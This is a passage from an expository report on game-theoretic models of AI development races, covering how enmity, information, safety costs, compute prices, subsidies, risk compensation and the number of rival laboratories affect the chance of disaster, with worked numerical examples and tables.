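With e = 1 and µ = 1.5 again, each of two teams chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team's capability averages 1.0, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. A team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses 0.75, the level every team chose when no team knew anyone's capability. All other teams choose less. With five teams, each chooses a fifth of its capability. The winner's capability averages 1.25, so its safety averages 0.25 and the risk is 75 per cent.

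### Every team knows every capability

If capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to leave the runner-up with no reason to overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and s its safety level. To win, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

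which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e.

Suppose the two strongest teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. With e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. In the second case, the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, and it already expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing.

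The leader takes no more care than this because the runner-up would then win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the runner-up's safety in this equilibrium as 1 − e times the leader's. In the example with e = 0.5, the runner-up's safety is 0.3, which makes the two teams' scores equal, so any extra care would put the leader behind.

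The average risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

when µ is below e. When µ is at least e, leads large enough for full safety become possible, and the formula gains the term (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

More teams make the race closer. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 1.5 it is 0.5 for two teams and 0.25 for five. With e = 1, the three cases compare as follows:

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
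|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

### What raises and lowers the risk

The same formulas, with less enmity or a larger role for skill, give these risks:

| Enmity (e) | µ | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

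A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, because skimping on safety gives a team less of an advantage. As µ approaches zero, teams give up safety altogether. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and "Racing to the Precipice" describes enmity as easier to influence. Teams or nations could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. With no enmity (e = 0), every team chooses full safety.

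Adding teams always raises the risk when teams have no information or full information, but it can lower the risk when information is private. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. This effect is too small to matter at low µ, because almost every team is weak compared with the cost of safety. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent. At µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This possible reduction in risk is therefore a poor reason to break up a project, and Armstrong and colleagues add that the separated teams would also have to forget each other's capabilities. In Gan's model, how hard each laboratory races as others join depends on whether the newcomers add to the total hazard.

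The most surprising result is that teams are safest throughout when they know no team's capability, not even their own. Teams that learn only their own capability (private information) take more risk on average. Learning their rivals' capabilities as well (public information) can increase or reduce the danger further, depending on e and µ. At e = 1, private and public information are equally dangerous up to µ = 1, and public information is worse beyond that. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, public information is slightly safer than private.

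The difference in risk between private and public information becomes large when skill matters a lot. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, a close race between the top two teams is enough to make the winner dangerous, and that probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public information can be safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

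These figures are averages over all possible capabilities. In a particular race, a leader that knows it is ahead by at least e will choose full safety, which removes the danger.

The result also concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of whether a rival is keeping a promise. Inspections in the abstention game showed whether a rival was keeping its promise, which made restraint easier. An inspector who visits a rival's data centre may well learn both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep what they know about their own capabilities secret when enmity or µ is high, but they acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement would need.

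### How far the assumptions carry the results

The abstract of the 2016 version offers practical lessons only on the condition that "these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the assumptions are open to challenge.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, but the mathematics does not include this process. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objects that a laboratory's safety effort may change radically over time, since its leaders may spend much more on safety once they believe that their current or upcoming work threatens human survival. The commenter therefore doubts that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress. This is a good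 objection to that result, because in the model a team learns from its capability only how well placed it is to win. In a real laboratory, rapid progress may also be the first sign that the danger is close.

The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Miles Brundage, whose comments *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, doubted that this was true of AI companies. Customers may reward responsible firms, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If these benefits outweighed the lost speed, every team would choose full safety without any agreement. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. A commenter replied that people trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where incentives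 do not already favour safety. That advice is reasonable, but it does not show how common those cases are.

As in the abstention game, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a careless team that loses does no harm. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct has more effect on the risk of disaster, because part of each team's safety effort then protects a rival's victory, which the team values less than its own.

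Bova and colleagues note that the disaster could be less severe than extinction, such as damage to critical infrastructure that leads to a complete ban on the technology, as long as every firm is left with nothing. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter asks whether the model is specific to AI at all, since a race in bioengineering would have the same payoffs. The 2013 report says that the model can apply to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

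Abraham and colleagues criticise the model for not accounting for the incentives behind players' investment decisions. The criticism is only partly fair, because enmity gives teams an incentive to skimp on safety, and a lower µ strengthens that incentive. But the model has no separate values for the size of the prize or the cost of taking part, and no status quo option, so it cannot show whether a team would be better off staying out of the race.

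### Where the race settles and whether an agreement would hold

The model's equilibria show how much safety teams choose when each pursues its own interests. In the model, teams cannot make offers, sign agreements, inspect one another or punish a breach. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could consider agreements to move away from the equilibrium, especially when µ is low, but they do not model such an agreement.

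The formulas can be used to check whether teams would keep an unenforced promise of full safety. In the no-information race with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team's expected payoff in equilibrium is 0.75/2, or 0.375. If both kept the promise, each would expect 0.50. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.90 while its rival kept the promise would win about 56 per cent of the time and expect 0.508. The promise is therefore not self-enforcing in a single race, although even a small penalty would remove the gain from breaking it.

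The equations also rule out the assurance game in this case. If all teams choose the same level of safety, there is only one level at which no team has a reason to change. When µ is at least en, that level is full safety, so the teams need no agreement. When µ is lower, each team has a reason to break any promise to take more care, even if it is confident that the others will keep theirs. Penalties or repeated dealings might make teams keep such promises, but studying that would require a model that includes them.

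Public information creates a different difficulty. If capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9 and both teams adopt full safety, the stronger team is certain to win. With e = 1, the weaker team gets nothing whether it signs or not. With e = 0.5, signing would raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.5, but it could then get almost 0.7 by cutting its safety to just under 0.7 and overtaking the leader. An agreement between unequal teams may therefore need to promise the loser something. Bova and colleagues extend the model this way by having every firm pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

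## How the size of the safety cost moves the outcome

The 2013 model represents the safety cost only through µ, which sets how far cutting corners can make up for a lack of capability. The running example measures it more directly, with the speed factor f. The more time safety work takes, the larger f is, and the greater the advantage of skipping it.

### Two thresholds

If only one developer skips the safety work, it wins with probability f/(f + 1) and its rival wins with probability 1/(f + 1). The four payoffs are therefore:

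- T = f(1 − d)/(f + 1)
- R = 1/2
- P = (1 − d)/2
- S = 1/(f + 1)

Mutual payment is stable if R is at least as large as T, which rearranges to

d ≥ (f − 1)/(2f).

Mutual skipping is stable if P is at least as large as S, which rearranges to

d ≤ (f − 1)/(f + 1).

When f is greater than 1, the second threshold is higher than the first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below both thresholds and an assurance game between them. Above both, each developer does best by paying the safety cost, whatever its rival does.

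| Speed factor (f) | Mutual payment is stable from d = | Mutual skipping is stable up to d = | Width of the assurance zone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 16.7% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 60% | 22.5 |
| 10 | 45% | 81.8% | 36.8 |

A larger tax widens both zones, but the assurance zone grows much faster. Between f = 1.5 and f = 4, the dilemma zone roughly doubles, while the assurance zone grows almost sevenfold. If the tax is small, trust rarely matters, because developers will nearly always either skip it or pay it regardless of what they expect from each other. If the tax is large, there is a wide range of risks at which the success of an agreement would depend on whether the developers trust each other.

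The first threshold never rises above 50 per cent, however large f is. When f is infinite, the thresholds are the same as in the abstention game on the same scale. Mutual restraint is then stable from 50 per cent upward, and mutual building is always stable.

We can also hold the risk fixed and vary the tax. At d = 0.30, both developers pay if f is below about 1.86, and they are in a dilemma if f is above 2.5. Research that cut f from 4 to 1.8 would therefore reduce the actual risk of disaster from 30 per cent to zero without any agreement. At d = 0.10, the same research would not reduce the risk, because mutual payment is stable only if f is 1.25 or less. Christiano's second approach, reducing the tax, can therefore work without an agreement, but the tax has to fall further when the risk is lower.

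These thresholds assume an enmity of 1. For lower enmity e, mutual payment is stable once d reaches e(f − 1)/(2f), so halving enmity halves the threshold. With f = 4, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the threshold from 37.5 to about 19 per cent.

### Lost money and lost speed

Safety work can also cost money without costing speed. Suppose it costs a developer k and leaves its chance of winning at one half. Paying then earns 0.5 − k and skipping earns 0.5 × (1 − d), whatever the rival does. A developer pays if k is below d/2, which is also the condition for both to prefer mutual payment to mutual skipping. There is no dilemma, however large k is. (With an enmity below 1 there could be one, because a careless winner would also destroy something its rival values.)

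How much speed a developer loses depends partly on where it gets the computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety does not change when capability advances arrive, while moving it from capability research delays them. In the paper's illustrative calibration, taking the computing power from customers and concentrating the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period.

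Even taking computing power from research slows progress less than proportionally. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, halving the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period from 18 to 22.1 months. This is because the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, and research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. However, a laboratory that serves fewer customers earns less and may later be unable to buy as many chips as its rivals, which can slow it down in a long race.

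Reducing the tax also helps only if developers respond to its size. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety and will choose the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. According to the post, developers do not necessarily choose this way. If they don't, an effective measure may go unused even if it sacrifices little usefulness.

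### Choosing how much to spend

A developer in the running example pays the whole tax or none of it. Jensen and colleagues let each developer decide how much computing power to buy, at a price r per unit, and how to divide it between safety (X_s) and performance (X_p). Safety again follows s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where θ is the size of the tax. Performance has a production function of its own,

p = B·X_p^β,

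where B measures how productive performance work is and β how quickly its results grow with computing power. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much computing power to double its performance.

Experiments show that neural networks tend to improve with computing power in the way the performance function describes. There is much less evidence for the safety function, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, though results on some safety benchmarks fit it.

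Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means a nine in ten chance that the developer causes no disaster. In the main version, every developer's system can cause one independently, and two developers with s = 9 both avoid it 81 per cent of the time. In the version that the running example resembles, only the winner's system is dangerous. If π is a developer's share of total performance, and so its chance of winning, its payoff in the main version is

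Zπ − (1 − Z)D − r(X_s + X_p),

where Z is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and D is what a disaster costs the developer. The prize is worth 1.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve for the equilibrium with a formula, so they used a program. It starts with a guess at each developer's plan, replaces each plan with the best reply to the other, and repeats until the plans stop changing. They tested each of their four claims at a finite set of parameter values and accepted it if it held at all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

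### When dearer computing power makes developers safer

Raising the price of computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Part of the reason is simple algebra. Substituting the performance function into the safety function gives

s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so a developer that cuts both by the same proportion becomes safer. Its system is less powerful and easier to make safe, which outweighs the loss of safety work.

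With α = β = 0.5, the turning point is θ = 1. Suppose dearer chips lead a developer with s = 9 to buy a quarter as much computing power for each purpose:

| Size of the tax (θ) | New level of s | Chance that the developer causes no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 18 | 95% |

This arithmetic assumes a fixed split between safety and performance, but real developers could change the split when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues allow for that in their computations and find the same turning point. A tax on chips could therefore make developers less safe if θ is small, and a general fall in chip prices could make them safer.

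### Subsidising one developer

A government or a cloud provider could also charge developers different prices for computing power. If a disaster also harms developers, a large enough subsidy to one of them brings the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certain. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. Unless θ is low, it leads the favoured developer to raise its performance faster than its safety, while the rival is still close enough to put pressure on it. The result for large subsidies also requires a prize of fixed size. If higher performance were valuable in itself, the favoured developer would have a reason to keep pursuing it after its rivals fell behind.

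When one developer is better at turning computing power into performance (a higher B), which one to subsidise depends on the tax, θ. If θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety, and helping the stronger one is better because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it. If θ is low and either system can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is worse because the weaker one cuts corners as it falls further behind. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is better whenever θ is above −1. In the paper's example, where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing power, subsidising nobody is safest at the highest values of θ shown.

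Developers may also disagree about how expensive safety is. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which A is really 10. One developer knows this, while the other believes that A is higher and that safety is therefore cheaper than it is. If the second developer is extremely overconfident, subsidising the first is better than subsidising the second, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the second is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the first can be worse.

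This happens because the two developers respond differently to pressure. In another set of examples, the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer is more inclined to cut corners when it is behind. The subsidy removes that temptation, and the more worried rival then sacrifices less safety to keep up. But when Jensen and colleagues made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the more worried developer became better at high values of θ.

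None of these subsidies requires the recipient to do anything in return. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future work to study a contract that offers a developer cheap computing power if it commits to a level of safety.

### Risk compensation

Safety research can lower f by making careful development cheaper, or lower d by making careless development less dangerous. In the running example, lowering d can increase the risk of disaster. With f = 1.5 and d = 0.25, both developers pay the safety cost and no disaster occurs. If research then reduces d to 0.15, both skip the safety cost and the risk of disaster is 15 per cent.

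This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an improvement has made each risky step less dangerous. Hedlund's survey in *Injury Prevention* describes the hypothesis that people "use up" the extra safety from measures such as seat belts and hard hats by acting more riskily. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1975 study in which Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect.

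The post shows that risk compensation does not need a rival. A single laboratory chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. Its system causes no catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Survival is worth C + k to the laboratory and catastrophe is worth 0, so k is the value of life without AI. The laboratory does best by choosing C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. With k = 1:

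| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |

More safety work makes catastrophe more likely here, because the laboratory uses it to build something it would not otherwise have built. The effect reverses once capability reaches a limit. If C cannot rise above 3, increasing S from 4 to 12 raises the chance of survival from 47 to 78 per cent. The post compares this to aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' first prototypes were too dangerous for anyone to fly regularly, so early safety improvements led to more crashes because people flew more. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

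### Two states that wait or deploy

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine risk compensation between rivals. In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can observe both levels. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

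A state that deploys the most capable version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying a version one level lower reduces that probability to δ₁. More capable versions are more likely to win, and the state with the more capable version tries first. If its attempt neither wins nor causes a disaster, the other state tries, and if that attempt also fails harmlessly, the race continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of failure or disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, where e is again enmity.

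In one of the draft's examples, e is 0.3, δ₁ is 5 per cent, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of gaining a level each period. The level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time, and the level-2 version does so 5 per cent of the time. If both states are at level 2 but deploy the safer level-1 version, the rules imply that each expects a payoff of −0.224. A state that switches alone to the level-2 version expects −(δ₀ + 0.014). Deployment of the level-1 version by both states is therefore stable only if δ₀ is at least about 21 per cent.

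| Risk of the level-2 version (δ₀) | Least dangerous stable outcome | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both deploy level 1 | 8.7% |
| 20% | Both deploy level 2 | 21% |
| 10% | Both deploy level 2 | 10.5% |
| 6% | Both deploy level 2 | 6.3% |

Reducing δ₀ from 22 to 20 per cent more than doubles the risk of disaster. In effect, this turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. At 22 per cent, a state that trusts its rival to deploy level 1 wants to do the same, but at 20 per cent it does better by switching to level 2. Further research has to bring δ₀ below about 8.3 per cent before the race is safer than it was at 22 per cent.

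Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for tied states, provided that δ₁ is low enough and the level-1 version's chance of failing harmlessly is in a middle range. For unequal states, they rely on computation. With the same numbers and one state a level ahead, both always deploy their most capable version if δ₀ is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is a safer equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, there is one in which both wait unless the laggard catches up. (A capable laggard facing a hostile leader may not wait at all.)

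Enmity makes these races more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. If enmity (e) is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the cautious outcome for tied states is stable only when δ₀ is above about 34 per cent. Below that level, hostile states are already deploying the riskier version, so making it safer reduces the danger. Friendlier states may still be holding back, and a small safety improvement can lead them to deploy it too. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes withhold a partial advance from rival powers until it can cut the risk substantially, or make the less powerful version safer to give states more reason to choose it.

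It is uncertain how often an improvement would backfire in practice. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others. In this model, companies choose a balance between safety and performance, and competition can wipe out all the benefit of a safety breakthrough until companies reach a level of performance that is too costly to exceed. But a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. The jumps in Stafford and colleagues' results arise partly because their states choose among a few versions of the technology instead of adjusting gradually. In Gan's calibrated race, requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety still lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

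A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objects that compensation is possible only if developers are holding back because of the danger, and doubts that they are. If developers are already going as fast as they can, making their systems safer reduces the risk without speeding them up. The post's author agrees that there was little restraint at the time of writing, but expects more as systems become more dangerous. OpenAI's pause in 2026 was restraint of this kind, though it does not show how readily the company would abandon that restraint after a safety advance.

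### When safety costs nothing or pays for itself

All these problems might disappear if customers insisted on safety. In the running example, f = 1 means safety work does not slow a developer down, and f below 1 means the careful developer is more likely to win. In either case, both thresholds are zero or negative, so paying the safety cost is the best choice at any positive risk.

Jensen and colleagues' model is less reassuring, because some risk of disaster remains even if θ is zero or negative. A developer still has to buy computing power for safety work, and could use that power to improve performance instead. Policies that help when the tax is large can do harm here. Since θ is below α/β, making computing power more expensive lowers safety, and making it cheaper raises it.

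Even for self-driving cars, Jensen and colleagues distinguish between improving a car and deciding how to use it. A manufacturer that lets its cars drive themselves in cities as well as on motorways offers customers more, but must do more safety work to keep risk at the same level. The tax can therefore be negative when the company invests in the technology and positive when it decides where to deploy it.

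Customers also have less reason to pay for safety that protects other people. A crash can hurt the passenger in a self-driving car, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness appears in intimate images made without their consent. Companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Customer demand may therefore make ordinary reliability profitable but still leave a positive tax on precautions against a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

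## How the number of rivals moves the outcome

The running example has two developers, but six companies signed the White House accord. As more rivals join a race, each has a smaller chance of winning, an agreement has more parties that could break it, and more systems could cause a disaster. These changes do not all affect the outcome in the same direction, and published models give different results on whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous.

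### The threshold for n developers

Let n equal developers play the tax game, with enmity at 1 as before. If all of them pay, each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that skips alone is f times as likely to win as any single rival, so it wins with probability f/(f + n − 1), and a share d of its wins end in disaster. Mutual payment is stable if

1/n ≥ f(1 − d)/(f + n − 1),

which rearranges to

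d ≥ (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/f).

If everyone else skips, a lone payer wins with probability 1/(1 + (n − 1)f). Comparing this with (1 − d)/n shows that mutual skipping is stable if

d ≤ (n − 1)(f − 1)/(1 + (n − 1)f).

With f = 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Developers (n) | Mutual payment is stable from d = | Mutual skipping is stable up to d = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.6% |
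| 10 | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Very many | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With two developers, being the only one to skip the safety cost raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, an improvement of a fifth. With five, it raises the chance from 20 to 27 per cent, an improvement of more than a third. As the number of developers grows, skipping alone multiplies the chance of winning by a factor that approaches f but never exceeds it, so the threshold never rises above 1 − 1/f, which is 33.3 per cent here.

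At d = 0.18, two developers are in an assurance game, and adding a third makes it a prisoner's dilemma. At d = 0.30, with up to six developers, each does best to pay the safety costs regardless of what the others do. With eight, each pays only if enough of the others do, and with eleven, none pays regardless of what the others do.

Reducing the safety tax can offset the effect of extra rivals. At d = 0.18, mutual payment is stable among two developers if f is at most about 1.56, and among five if f is at most about 1.29.

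### Trusting several rivals at once

Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that each of its four rivals will comply. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. With nine rivals it is 39 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, because the same inspectorate or political crisis may affect every party. Without that assumption, the chance that all four comply could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent.

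In the abstention game, a single builder is enough to end everyone's restraint. Suppose that building still improves a side's prospects by (1 − p)W, however many others build. To abstain, a side must then be as confident that all its rivals will abstain as it would need to be about a single rival. With W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.15, it needs to be 63 per cent sure. If it thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to abstain, the chance that all of them do is 66 per cent with four rivals, so it abstains. With five, the chance falls to 59 per cent, and it builds.

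Cheating does less damage in the tax game, because developers that pay can still win against one that doesn't. With five developers and f = 1.5, one cheat among a developer's four rivals raises the risk at which paying is best from 26.7 to 27.3 per cent, and four cheats raise it to 28.6 per cent. An agreement to pay for safety can therefore survive a breach that would end an agreement not to build, unless its terms release everyone as soon as one party cheats.

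### When extra rivals make developers more careful

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a race is most reckless with two players and gets safer as more players join. Each of N players chooses x, which measures how few restrictions it puts on its technology. The technology triggers a catastrophe above some level of x that nobody knows in advance, so the risk depends only on the highest x chosen. If there is no catastrophe, a player wins with probability equal to its x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive a stronger technology is. The payoff is π for winning and 0 for losing, and every player gets −1 in a catastrophe.

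A player whose recklessness x is below the highest can loosen its restrictions without adding to the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x. The player that values winning most determines how low this shared level can be. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint doesn't reduce the risk if the others have no restrictions. If α is large enough, it is the only equilibrium, even when the prize is very small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

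A safer equilibrium requires

α(N − 1)π/(N(N + π)) ≤ ε(x),

where π is the highest value that any player puts on winning and ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 per cent. In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe P rises in a straight line with x, which makes ε equal to P/(1 − P). The lowest possible risk then follows directly from the condition. The table gives it for π = 0.1 and α = 30, along with the risk when players can also make large jumps in x:

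| Players | Lowest risk from the condition | Lowest risk if players can also make large jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

The two columns differ because the condition only ensures that no player gains from a small increase in x. With ten players at a risk of 21 per cent, a player that raised its x by a tenth would increase its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent and add only about two percentage points to the risk. If we also require that no player gains from a larger increase like this, extra players still help, but much less than the formula suggests.

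More rivals help because a catastrophe is about equally bad for a player however many others there are, while a small increase in x is less likely to decide the contest when there are more players. Polborn proves the result for π of at most 1. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between the status quo and a 50-50 gamble between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe.

We can produce the same effect in the tax game with two changes. Suppose that a careless system can cause a disaster even if it loses the race, and that a disaster costs each developer L on top of any prize it would have won. A lone skipper wins with probability w = f/(f + n − 1) and earns w(1 − d) − Ld. Mutual payment is therefore stable if

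d ≥ (w − 1/n)/(w + L).

With f = 1.5 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.94 per cent for two developers, 0.71 per cent for five and 0.42 per cent for ten, so an agreement becomes easier to sustain as the number of developers grows. With L = 0, the formula gives the original thresholds, which rise with the number of developers.

Both changes are necessary. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the threshold rises with n for any value of L, because a developer that alone skips the safety costs rarely wins against many rivals and so rarely causes the disaster. Whether extra rivals make an agreement harder to keep therefore depends on what a developer has to lose besides the race and on whether losers can also cause disasters.

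### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

The number of firms has the opposite effect in the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn. In Polborn's earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions for a player is that they weaken it in the contest. In the newer one, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, they devote more of the pool to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

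Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 to every firm, and δ is the risk of doom when AGI arrives. Achieving AGI is then worth (1 − δ) − 9δ, or 1 − 10δ, which is positive only if δ is below 10 per cent. Suppose also that δ is 6 per cent with two firms, 9 per cent with three and 12 per cent with four. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.4 with two firms, 0.1 with three and −0.2 with four. All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each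 still wants to be the one that achieves it, because a rival's success would be worth −1.08.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner on average, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because developers can spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting access to computing power could therefore raise that risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

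Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because common rules relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect.

Firms race at a loss in this way because a disaster hurts them just as much if a rival causes it. Legal liability would change that by making a firm's own disaster more expensive to it than a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction, after which nobody could sue. The paper reasons that survivable disasters and extinction come from the same alignment failures, and that a developer cannot reliably tell beforehand which it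 would cause.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can speed firms up or slow them down. First-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but firms may also hold back to free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments.

### The value of one month's delay

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a rule that bound them all. The model covers a takeoff period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. Each devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety, a constant share of its choosing to capability research, and the rest to serving customers.

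In the model, using a powerful system adds danger each month, and training a more powerful one adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both dangers. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer at that level.

Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H, which is the hazard rate summed over the whole period. If V is 1 per cent a month, another month of delay lowers H by 0.01. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

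To see when a laboratory would accept another month of delay, compare what it gains and loses by arriving a month earlier:

1. It adds V/N to the industry's cumulative hazard, because each laboratory's system accounts for one Nth of the total.
2. It receives everything a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
3. It improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ. When all laboratories are level, this raises its expected payoff by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain together.

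The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. A common rule delays every laboratory together, so the whole hazard counts in the decision and everyone's chance of the prize stays the same. The hurdle under this rule is just r.

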